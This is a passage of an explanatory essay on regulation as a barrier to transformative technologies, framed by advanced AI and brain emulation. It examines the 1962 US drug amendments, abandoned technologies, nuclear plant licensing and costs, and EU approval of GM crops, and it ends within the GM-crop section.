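# Regulation as a barrier to transformative technologies: what past cases show about advanced AI and brain emulation

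## How regulation can slow, stop or reshape a technology

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Regulation is any legally binding constraint on a technology, such as a ban, licence, approval rule, funding restriction, liability for harm or export control. Governments have regulated nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and research on human embryos. Some rules held a technology back for decades, while others lapsed within a few years or drove the work to other countries.

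The same question now applies to advanced AI and to whole brain emulation, a much less familiar idea. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls a human emulation that can work an "em". Because an em would be software, its owner could copy it and run it at different speeds. A firm could train one em as an engineer and then employ a thousand copies. Hanson also expects that places allowing ems would grow faster than places banning them, which would limit what a ban could achieve.

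### What a rule does, and where it bites

A rule can delay a technology, prevent it, relocate it or change its design. Delay is the simplest of these effects. According to admittedly crude data in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and about twenty-seven months after 1967. The drugs still arrived, but later. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, so it aims only to delay.

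Italy's ban on all nuclear power, which Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts cites in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is an example of prevention. Such a ban prevents a technology only within one country and only while it remains in force. If a later parliament repeals it, the ban will have caused a long delay instead.

Relocation happens when work moves from a country that restricts it to one that does not. Grabowski and colleagues report that after 1962 a growing share of drugs discovered in the United States went on sale first or only in Britain, and by the 1970s American firms were doing noticeably more of their research abroad.

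A rule changes the design of a technology when the public gets a different product from the one it would have had without the rule. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) gives an example from the drug industry. Before 1962, important new drugs entered categories of medicine that made up, on average, 1.82 percent of all prescriptions. Afterwards the average was 3.49 percent. Because approval had a large fixed cost, companies had turned towards bigger markets and neglected medicines for rare diseases. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, traces the idea of an "orphaned" drug to these years.

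Three of those four examples come from a single US statute, so asking whether a law "slowed" a technology is of little use without also asking what else the law did.

A rule's effect also depends on whether it covers research, inputs, sale or use. Rules on research govern who may run an experiment and how. For example, ethics committees called institutional review boards are part of the reason that challenge trials, which test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, are rare. Rules on inputs restrict something the work needs, as US export controls on advanced AI chips do. Rules on sale keep a finished product off the market until it meets some standard. Rules on use limit what people may do with a technology that still exists. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, for instance, but the chemistry of cloud seeding remained available to anyone. A single law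 can cover some of these areas and not others. After 1962, American drug law closely controlled testing and sale but left doctors almost free to use an approved drug as they liked.

Korzekwa argues that limits on deploying a technology also hold back its development, because most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them. A rule that keeps production low therefore keeps costs high, which in turn keeps production low. His main example is nuclear reactors.

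### Why delay is hard to measure

The delay a rule causes is the time between when a technology would have arrived without the rule and when it did arrive. The actual date is on record, but researchers have to estimate the other from the trend before the rule or from a country that lacked it, and either can mislead. A technology may be late because it cost too much, because few people wanted it or because it didn't work. A law that came into force at about the same time will then look responsible for the delay.

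The US drug amendments of 1962 show how much room this leaves for disagreement, even with good annual data and a known date for the rule.

### A worked example: the 1962 drug amendments

Under a 1938 law, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could then sell it unless the agency objected within a set time. The FDA used this law to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy, off the American market. But some 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, almost without supervision, as the political scientist David Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit for FDA objections,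 and gave the agency control over tests on people.

The burden of proof grew enormously. Seidman gives page counts from one company, Parke-Davis: 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. (Some of that growth came before the amendments.)

What happened to the supply of drugs? Peltzman counted "new chemical entities", drugs with a single active formula that nobody had marketed before. The United States gained 41.5 of them a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To find out how much of that fall the law had caused, he needed an estimate of the drugs that would have appeared without it, and he built one from demand. Companies, he assumed, want a certain stock of drugs on the market, and the size of that stock depends on how big they expect the market to be. Each year they close part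 of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. In symbols,

n(t) = a + b·X(t−2) + c·P(t−2) − k·N(t−1)

where n is the number of new drugs in year t, X is the (logged) number of prescriptions sold, P is the (logged) spending on doctors' services, and N is the stock of drugs already introduced. The two-year lag stands for development time, and both market measures are three-year averages. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948–62. It accounted for 80 percent of the variation, and k came out at 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap in a year.

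He then put the market sizes for the years after 1962 into the equation, which gave an average of 41 new drugs a year, compared with an actual figure of 16. He attributed the whole difference of 25 a year, a fall of about 60 percent, to the law.

Further evidence supports the regression, which used only fifteen data points. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, and the regression tracked that earlier drop using market conditions alone. A separate estimate, based on differences between 42 categories of medicine, also predicted no fall after 1962. New drug introductions held up better in Britain, which did not yet have such a law. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

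Still, every variable in the equation relates to demand, so the figure of 25 also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues made this objection in 1978 and listed other possible causes. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Better toxicology might have led companies to run longer and costlier tests voluntarily. Thalidomide might have frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott had told a Senate hearing that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

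Their remedy was to use Britain as a control. British companies faced the same science and the same scare, and Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The three economists compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, at 1963 prices:

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
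| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Roughly, then, the United States had the same threefold fall as Britain and a further twofold fall of its own. This is consistent with the fuller regressions by Grabowski and colleagues, in which the amendments raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise.

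This is far less than "all of it", though Peltzman counted drugs, while Grabowski and colleagues measured the cost of each. The estimate is also deliberately low. British firms developed many of their drugs with American buyers in mind, so the American law probably reduced British productivity too, and the method counts that as a natural decline. However, the British figures cover only two years before 1962, which is little evidence for a trend. The law very likely caused a large part of the fall in new drugs, but nobody has established how large.

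Such estimates can depend heavily on which years the data cover. In 1972 the economist Martin Baily used American data to 1969 to try to separate the effect of the law from that of running out of easy discoveries, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues re-ran his equation with five more years of data, to 1974, the effect of running out of easy discoveries shrank to almost nothing.

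The political debate went differently. According to Seidman, the FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the total number of drugs was irrelevant and that the flow of important ones had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed him to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman declined, saying that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that his case collapsed. Peltzman was logically right, since nobody can name a drug that was never developed, but Nelson's reaction was understandable because such a loss is very hard to show to a committee.

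The pharmacologist William Wardell did name drugs. He compared the two countries medicine by medicine, and the FDA took his work seriously. Part of the lag he found was in cardiovascular drugs. The agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972, and members of its staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had held the power to block them. The FDA began to clear such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell testified that things had improved markedly. The statute had not changed, so some of the delay came from how officials applied the law, and they could remove it without going back to Congress.

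*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, credits later US laws with helping to raise the number of approvals. It also reports that more than half of the products used a special designation or a faster route, though it is unknown how many would have been approved anyway by the ordinary route. The 1962 amendments are still disputed. In a winter 2024–25 article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson called them a second thalidomide tragedy, worse than the first. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, from 2026, cites Peltzman's 1973 paper as having found no measurable gain in safety, but Peltzman says in that paper that he does not treat the effects on safety, and refers readers to a longer study.

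### Technologies that nobody built

Restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had a strong incentive to pursue, is harder to study than the drug case, where the industry kept working and kept records. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI, on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, surveys possible cases. States considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early project similar to the internet. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

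Maas thinks that such lists are too short. People remember the weapons that states build and the arms treaties that fail, but mostly forget the proposals that went nowhere. When a state drops a promising technology, later observers also tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state knew this. Judging from the well-known cases therefore makes restraint seem rarer than it is.

But sometimes the observers are right that the technology would not have worked or would have cost far too much. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The batteries of the time seem a likelier cause, since buyers who wanted to tour were partly asking for more range. Maas also says that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and that in some of his cases the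 decision-makers simply judged the technology unworkable or redundant. Even good records may not show the motive. A list of this kind can therefore omit the lost cases and include some that were really engineering failures. It also doesn't give a rate of restraint, which would require knowing how many tempting technologies there were.

AI Impacts tries to apply a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes an aircraft dropped for its cost or a programme ended by bureaucratic infighting. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and record how much value the actor gave up and why.

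The October 2023 version of AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has only three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming), nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. Eleven more are listed only as "plausible", including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans. How a case is classified can depend heavily on the definition used, as with Excalibur, an American missile-defence project. Maas counts it among the projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which has not investigated it, lists it separately as a possible failure to pursue self-interest for some other reason.

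The estimated sums are enormous but imprecise. The list puts the value of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and the loss from forgoing challenge trials for COVID-19 at a similar amount, plus 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa puts the value of the same trials at "billions or trillions", a thousandfold range. He also says the main weakness of all three cases is that it is unclear who would have collected the money. Earlier vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the public but perhaps rather little to Pfizer. If nobody in a position to act stood to gain much, there was little temptation to resist. Law was also not the only barrier. On Korzekwa's account, climate scientists and campaigners stopped geoengineering research, largely without any statute.

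These sources suggest which features of a technology, and of the rules governing it, might make delay last. For the technology, Maas points to long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds all of these weak or absent in AI. Korzekwa adds visibility, since an inspector can easily spot a half-built reactor, while a data centre training an AI model looks much like one updating a search engine. For the rules, Korzekwa stresses that regulators take the blame for a bad approval and get little credit for a good one. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, had made the same complaint, saying that his agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Each of these explanations is a guess from a handful of cases and has to be tested against the histories of particular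 technologies.

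## Nuclear power: licensing, delay and cost

Nuclear power is an unusually well-documented test of these ideas. American utilities began building dozens of reactors in the late 1960s and the 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nobody started another for about thirty years, although no federal law forbade it. Regulation had made reactors more expensive, probably by a lot, and this is the usual explanation for the halt. But much of the increase had other causes, and studies disagree about how much each contributed.

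### How American licensing raised the cost

A utility needed a permit to start building a nuclear plant and a separate licence to run it once it was finished. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The regulator could change its requirements in the years between the two approvals. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) quotes the energy analyst Charles Komanoff's count of the regulator's guides on acceptable reactor design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

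Many of the new requirements applied to plants that were already half built. If engineers know in advance that a pipe must pass through a steel beam, they design the beam with a hole. If they learn this after the beam is up, workers have to cut and reinforce it on site or reroute the pipe, which may disturb another system, while other crews wait. At Diablo Canyon in California, a crew that found two parts colliding had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and work elsewhere until it received a drawing and an approval. Each change took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them. Because the scope of the work kept changing, utilities often paid contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

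A 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites found that each lost 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. New rules caused some of this waste, but missing tools are usually the fault of whoever runs the site.

Environmental law added another step in 1971, when a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to carry out a full environmental review of every plant. The ruling lengthened schedules, but costs were already rising. According to a Commission report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, they rose 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968, partly for reasons that also affected coal and oil plants.

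Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities were building about a third of the American fleet at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, so the regulator's response affected many unfinished plants. The Institute for Progress reports an estimate that the required changes added 10 percent to a new plant's labour costs and 15 percent to its materials costs. Utilities also had to pay for rework on plants already under construction.

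Some of the new rules addressed real dangers. Reactor designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. A Cato Institute article on carbon taxes cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned a room full of cables.

Delay also costs money by itself, because the utility pays interest on its loans for years before it has any electricity to sell. Leaving inflation aside, suppose that a reactor needs $3 billion of labour, materials and equipment, and that the utility borrows at 8 percent and spends an equal amount at the end of each year. By opening day it owes

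D = (K/T) · ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

where K is the $3 billion, T the number of years and r the interest rate. Over five years the debt comes to $3.52 billion, and over ten years to $4.35 billion. The five extra years add about $830 million, or 28 percent of the original outlay, and the plant is no bigger or better for it. Delay late in the project is worse. If the utility spends everything in the first five years and then waits another five for its licence, it owes $5.17 billion, so the same delay costs twice as much.

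The actual figures were about this large or larger. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

### What the accounts show

The Energy Information Administration, in *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), compared what 75 American plants cost with what their owners had expected. The costs below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in a night.

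| Construction began | Plants | Expected cost | Actual cost | Expected months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The shorter building times at the end may well result from how the sample was chosen. It includes only plants due to open by the end of 1986, so a reactor begun in 1977 could be included only if construction had gone fairly quickly. The agency suggested that the shorter times might reflect growing experience.

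The real cost, including interest and price rises, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. The agency's economists attributed three-quarters of that increase to the extra labour, materials and equipment each plant needed, and the rest to financing, higher input prices and longer schedules.

Inflation accounts for much of the difference between that quarter and interest's 65 percent share of the bill. Prices rose so fast in the 1970s that the real interest rate on construction loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. At a real rate near zero, the five-year delay in the example above would add almost nothing in real terms. So delay put utilities under severe financial strain, but it explains less of the real increase than the extra work does.

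The agency tried to isolate how much regulation had added to the work each plant needed, but failed. The number of rules and the industry's experience both grew steadily over time, so it used the date construction began as a stand-in for both. With other factors held constant, real overnight costs rose about 9 percent for each year later that construction began, but that figure also includes the effect of anything else that changed over time. The agency also found that a 1 percent longer construction period was associated with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost, but it could not tell whether new rules, design changes or low productivity explained the link.

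Management left a clearer mark. Utilities that ran their own construction built for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers, and both groups worked under the same federal rules. (The more capable utilities may have been the ones that chose to do it themselves.)

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that across 107 American plants, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Costs also rose, though less steeply, within each of the four most widely built standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The researchers then compared 61 items in the government's accounts for one type of Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The reactor model had stayed the same, but planning, checking and supervising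 its construction took far more people.

They did not calculate how much of that 72 percent came from regulation. They estimated regulation's role only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise to safety inspections and similar interference with work on site, about 30 percent to research and redesign, and the remaining roughly 40 percent to worsening performance from problems that no rule directly imposed, such as poor morale and badly managed supplies.

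The split depends heavily on judgement. Between 1976 and 1987, workers installed steel 40 percent more slowly and concrete 50 percent more slowly, and the researchers had to divide that slowdown among all three causes. Productivity fell especially sharply between 1979 and 1980, while the NRC was responding to Three Mile Island. Safety was also one motive for the redesign. Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, and its separate steel shell is five times as thick as the old liner. So 30 percent is probably too low for the containment building, but it could be too high for a whole plant, because the containment is the largest safety structure on the site and accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of the total cost. The Institute for Progress still quotes the figure as a minimum for whole plants.

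The same article cites a much larger estimate for an earlier period. A 1980 study attributed a 176 percent increase in plant cost to new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. In Energy Information Administration data, overnight costs rose by about 200 percent between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1972–73, so an effect of that size would account for nearly all of that rise. Regulation may have mattered more in those years than later.

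### South Korea and France

Comparing countries provides a check, as comparing the United States with Britain did for drug law. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the widest comparison in 2016, covering the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their paper, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Lovering and her colleagues do not estimate how much of the American increase was due to regulation.

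*Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, compares nuclear construction in the United States and France. American overnight costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island, and by the late 1970s construction routinely took 150 to 200 months. France built its 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months each. French costs rose only modestly within that series, with larger increases when the country moved to more complex designs.

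South Korea reported that its costs fell by half between its first reactor, begun in 1971, and its most recent ones. It skipped the experimental stage by importing large foreign reactors, and a single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all its plants.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject the original paper's conclusion about the technology. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and other expenses, and that the Korean figures come from the utility and were not independently audited. Costs in almost every other country rose from the 1970s onwards. They add that the early declines in the series come largely from small demonstration reactors that have little in common with modern plants. They also complained that outsiders could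 not check the data, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download.

Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, add that recent Korean plants cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, still at the high end of what reactors begun in the 1970s cost worldwide. South Korea's costs may have fallen partly because they started high. Gilbert and colleagues also point out that the Lovering paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, and suspect that some of its cost figures are estimates for unfinished plants.

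These criticisms weaken the claim that reactors have no inherent cost problem, but they weaken the contrast between France and the United States much less. The missing French expenses equal about 14 percent of construction cost, whereas American costs rose roughly tenfold. Including interest would probably widen the gap, since American plants took about twice as long to build.

France and South Korea also regulated their reactors, but each had one main builder repeating a design, and for a long time France avoided changing the requirements partway through a project. More recently, the Flamanville reactor faced new requirements when manufacturers were already making large components, which the Institute for Progress says added years. The French record fits the view that unstable rules do more damage than strict ones. It fits equally well with the view that a single experienced builder matters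 most, and we can't separate the two explanations with only a handful of countries to compare.

American plants also varied widely in cost and construction time. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, under the same regulator as the worst projects. Projects with no nuclear regulator also run over budget. Gilbert and colleagues give average cost overruns of 117 percent for reactors, 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, 13 percent for plants that burn fuels such as coal and gas, and 1 percent for solar farms. Part of the problem is probably the difficulty of building something enormous on site.

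None of these studies attributes any of the cost increase to weaker demand, but weaker demand did lead to cancellations. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep growing at its post-war pace, and when growth slowed in the 1970s they needed fewer plants of any kind. Koomey and colleagues report that 40 percent of American nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The accident and its aftermath can't have caused those cancellations, though demand doesn't explain all of them either, because regulation had already raised costs by then.

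### Italy and Germany leave

Licensing in the United States made reactors expensive but let each utility decide whether to buy one. Italy and Germany removed that choice by ending nuclear power nationally. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to shut down its reactors, and it closed the last three in April 2023.

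Countries' exits from nuclear power are better evidence of restraint than the American pause. Construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a finished reactor is fairly cheap to run. The high price of new plants may explain why utilities don't order them, but it hardly explains why governments close working ones. AI Impacts attributes these decisions to local opposition that grew into national movements, helped by accidents that served as warnings. It estimates that countries gave up benefits worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year and lost 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, presumably because people burned dirtier fuels instead.

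A legislated exit from nuclear power also works faster than a decline like the American one, and its cause is easier to identify. Germany's decision dates to a few months in 2011, while economists still disagree about how much of the American decline to blame on the regulator. But a parliament can later repeal a ban on nuclear power. The United States had no ban to repeal, and by the 2000s it had few companies or crews left that knew how to build a reactor.

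### Attempts to reverse course

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of new reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The rules have changed slowly. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the NRC had still not issued final regulations under the Act. The agency proposed a broad overhaul in September 2026 and completed its first major reactor rule under the order in October. That rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors.

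Permits came sooner. The NRC approved three advanced reactor projects for construction in 2026:

| Project | Permit | Review | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | 4 March | under 18 months | construction under way, completion expected in 2031 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | 28 September | 14 months | the first small modular reactor with a permit |
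| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | 9 November | within an 18-month schedule | Dow has not decided whether to build |

The reforms explain only part of the faster licensing. TerraPower applied in March 2024, before the Act became law, and received its permit under the old regulations. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the NRC finished its technical review nine months earlier than it had estimated. TerraPower had prepared for years with NRC staff and submitted 14,000 pages. As with the heart drugs that the FDA had held up, officials could move faster without new rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) gives the 14-month figure for Clinch River. Its owner applied in spring 2025, so the order's deadline may have helped there.

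A quick review also solves only a small part of the old problem. The worst delays of the 1970s came after utilities had their construction permits, and the three new projects have the same kind of permit. Each needs a separate licence before it can operate, and the NRC stated that the Kemmerer permit "does not constitute approval of the design". If requirements change before 2031, TerraPower could face the same rework. Requirements changed for the AP1000 in 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval, when the NRC required the reactor's containment to withstand aircraft strikes. The change has been partly blamed for delays at two plants. The owners abandoned one of them, VC Summer in South Carolina, after spending $9 billion.

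Money is a separate obstacle. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (Simon August, 2026) quotes Dow as saying that the permit is not a final decision to go ahead. *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* (The Western Journal, 2026) reports that the government has offered up to $400 million each to Clinch River and a project in Michigan, and a loan of up to $1.52 billion to restart the closed Palisades plant next to the Michigan site.

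### Holding back without a treaty

No treaty required any of these countries to give up nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear weapons, explicitly protects its members' right to build reactors. Several features of the technology made it easier for these countries to hold back.

Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal or gas, so a country that gives up reactors still has electricity, but at a somewhat higher price or with dirtier air. Even $10 billion a year is a small fraction of the German or Italian economy today. A country can also import nuclear power from a neighbour. Italy buys electricity from France, which generates most of its own from reactors, so the Italian ban partly moved the industry abroad, and Italians continued to use some nuclear power.

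Reactors are also easy to oppose. They are large, stay in one place for decades and need the consent of a few utilities and officials. People living nearby bear most of the accident risk, while customers across the grid share the benefits. Opponents could concentrate on a single site such as Bodega Bay, where the utility cancelled its reactor in 1964, well before a national anti-nuclear movement formed.

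High costs also helped limit the construction of nuclear plants. When a utility cancelled an overpriced reactor in 1978 because it no longer needed the power, the decision took no restraint. Scarcity of domestic fuel encouraged some countries to build reactors, but not all. France and South Korea have little coal or gas of their own and kept building, while Italy, which is in much the same position, abandoned nuclear power.

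Rivalry between states mattered much less for nuclear power than it does for weapons. Arms control depends on each state believing that its rivals will hold back too. Italy and Germany didn't need that assurance to give up nuclear power, because their own reactors would not have protected them from anything France could do with its reactors. Some writers expect AI rules to resemble arms control more than reactor regulation.

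## Genetically modified crops: approval rules in Europe and the case of Golden Rice

Farmers in the European Union (EU) grow almost no genetically modified (GM) crops, although the EU has never banned them. Italy and Germany, by contrast, ended nuclear power by open national decisions. A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from an unrelated species. Rules on gene splicing in laboratories date from the 1970s. The European rules apply when the plant leaves the laboratory, and officials approved nothing under them for more than five years.

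### How the EU approves a crop, or doesn't

A company applies for approval through a national authority and submits data on the plant's DNA, its toxicity and its effects on the environment. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, assesses the risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives. A vote for or against needs a qualified majority, currently 55 percent of countries with 65 percent of the population. If neither side has one, the countries vote again in an appeal committee, and if that vote is also deadlocked, as usually happens, the Commission decides alone. Companies need permission both to grow a crop and to import it, and many now apply only to import.

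An earlier version of this procedure, from 1990, stopped working in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together the five countries had 30 of the 87 weighted votes, enough to block any approval, since approval required 62.

If ministers did not act on a proposal within three months, the law required the Commission to adopt it, so their inaction alone should not have blocked approvals. But the Commission stopped sending them proposals. A single country could also hold up a crop at the last step, as France did by withholding its final consent for two types of oilseed rape that the Commission had approved in 1997. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn,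 for import only.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU replied that no moratorium existed. In 2006 a WTO panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to at least August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, and it ruled against nine bans that six countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

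The ruling had little effect on the growing of GM crops in Europe. The moratorium had already ended, so the panel asked for no remedy for it. Ministers repeatedly voted down Commission proposals to lift the national bans. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010.

Approvals for growing GM crops remained stalled. The seed company Pioneer had applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 countries opposed it, but they fell short of a qualified majority, so the law left the decision to the Commission, which never approved the maize for growing. A 2015 directive let a country forbid an approved crop on its own territory for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without having to show any danger. By that October, 17 countries and four regions had used it. The practical effect was modest because only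 one crop was approved for growing, a maize approved in 1998 called MON810 that makes its own insecticide.

### Where the crops went instead

ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, counted 190 million hectares of them worldwide in 2019. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had 161 million, while the EU had 0.11 million, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal. But Europe imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM, to feed livestock. The rules moved production abroad more than they ended consumption, as with the nuclear electricity that Italy buys from France.

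Some of the research also left Europe. The German chemical company BASF waited about thirteen years for permission to grow Amflora, a potato with starch for making paper, and received it in 2010. Two years later it gave up selling GM crops in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant science division to North Carolina. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new crops in the EU.

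Law was not the only reason. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from the campaign site GMWatch, attributes the near absence of GM crops to opposition from consumers and the market. Madriz Sørensen (2026), a patent lawyer for biotech firms and so on the other side of the debate, also notes in *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* that European markets never embraced GM crops.

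France offers a rough test of whether the law or weak demand did more to limit GM crops. French farmers planted about 5,000 hectares of MON810, a GM maize, in 2006 and about 22,000 in 2007. The government banned it early in 2008 and planting stopped. Demand was therefore growing when the ban began, although 22,000 hectares was less than 1 percent of French maize. Shoppers who refuse GM bread may have little effect on demand for GM animal feed, because European law does not require a label on meat from animals that ate it. The law was therefore probably the tighter limit on feed crops. Faster approval might not have helped much with food sold in shops, because supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients by 1999.

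The cost of approval also influenced which crops companies developed. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies in 2011 for their trade association, CropLife International. A new GM trait took them an average of 13 years and cost $136 million, including $35 million for regulatory tests and paperwork across all the countries where they sought approval. In a similar survey in 2022, the regulatory cost was about $43 million and the total time was more than 16 years. Companies answering such surveys have an interest in reporting high figures. Between 1996 and 2015, the EU alone took nearly five years on average to approve a crop, in most cases only for import.

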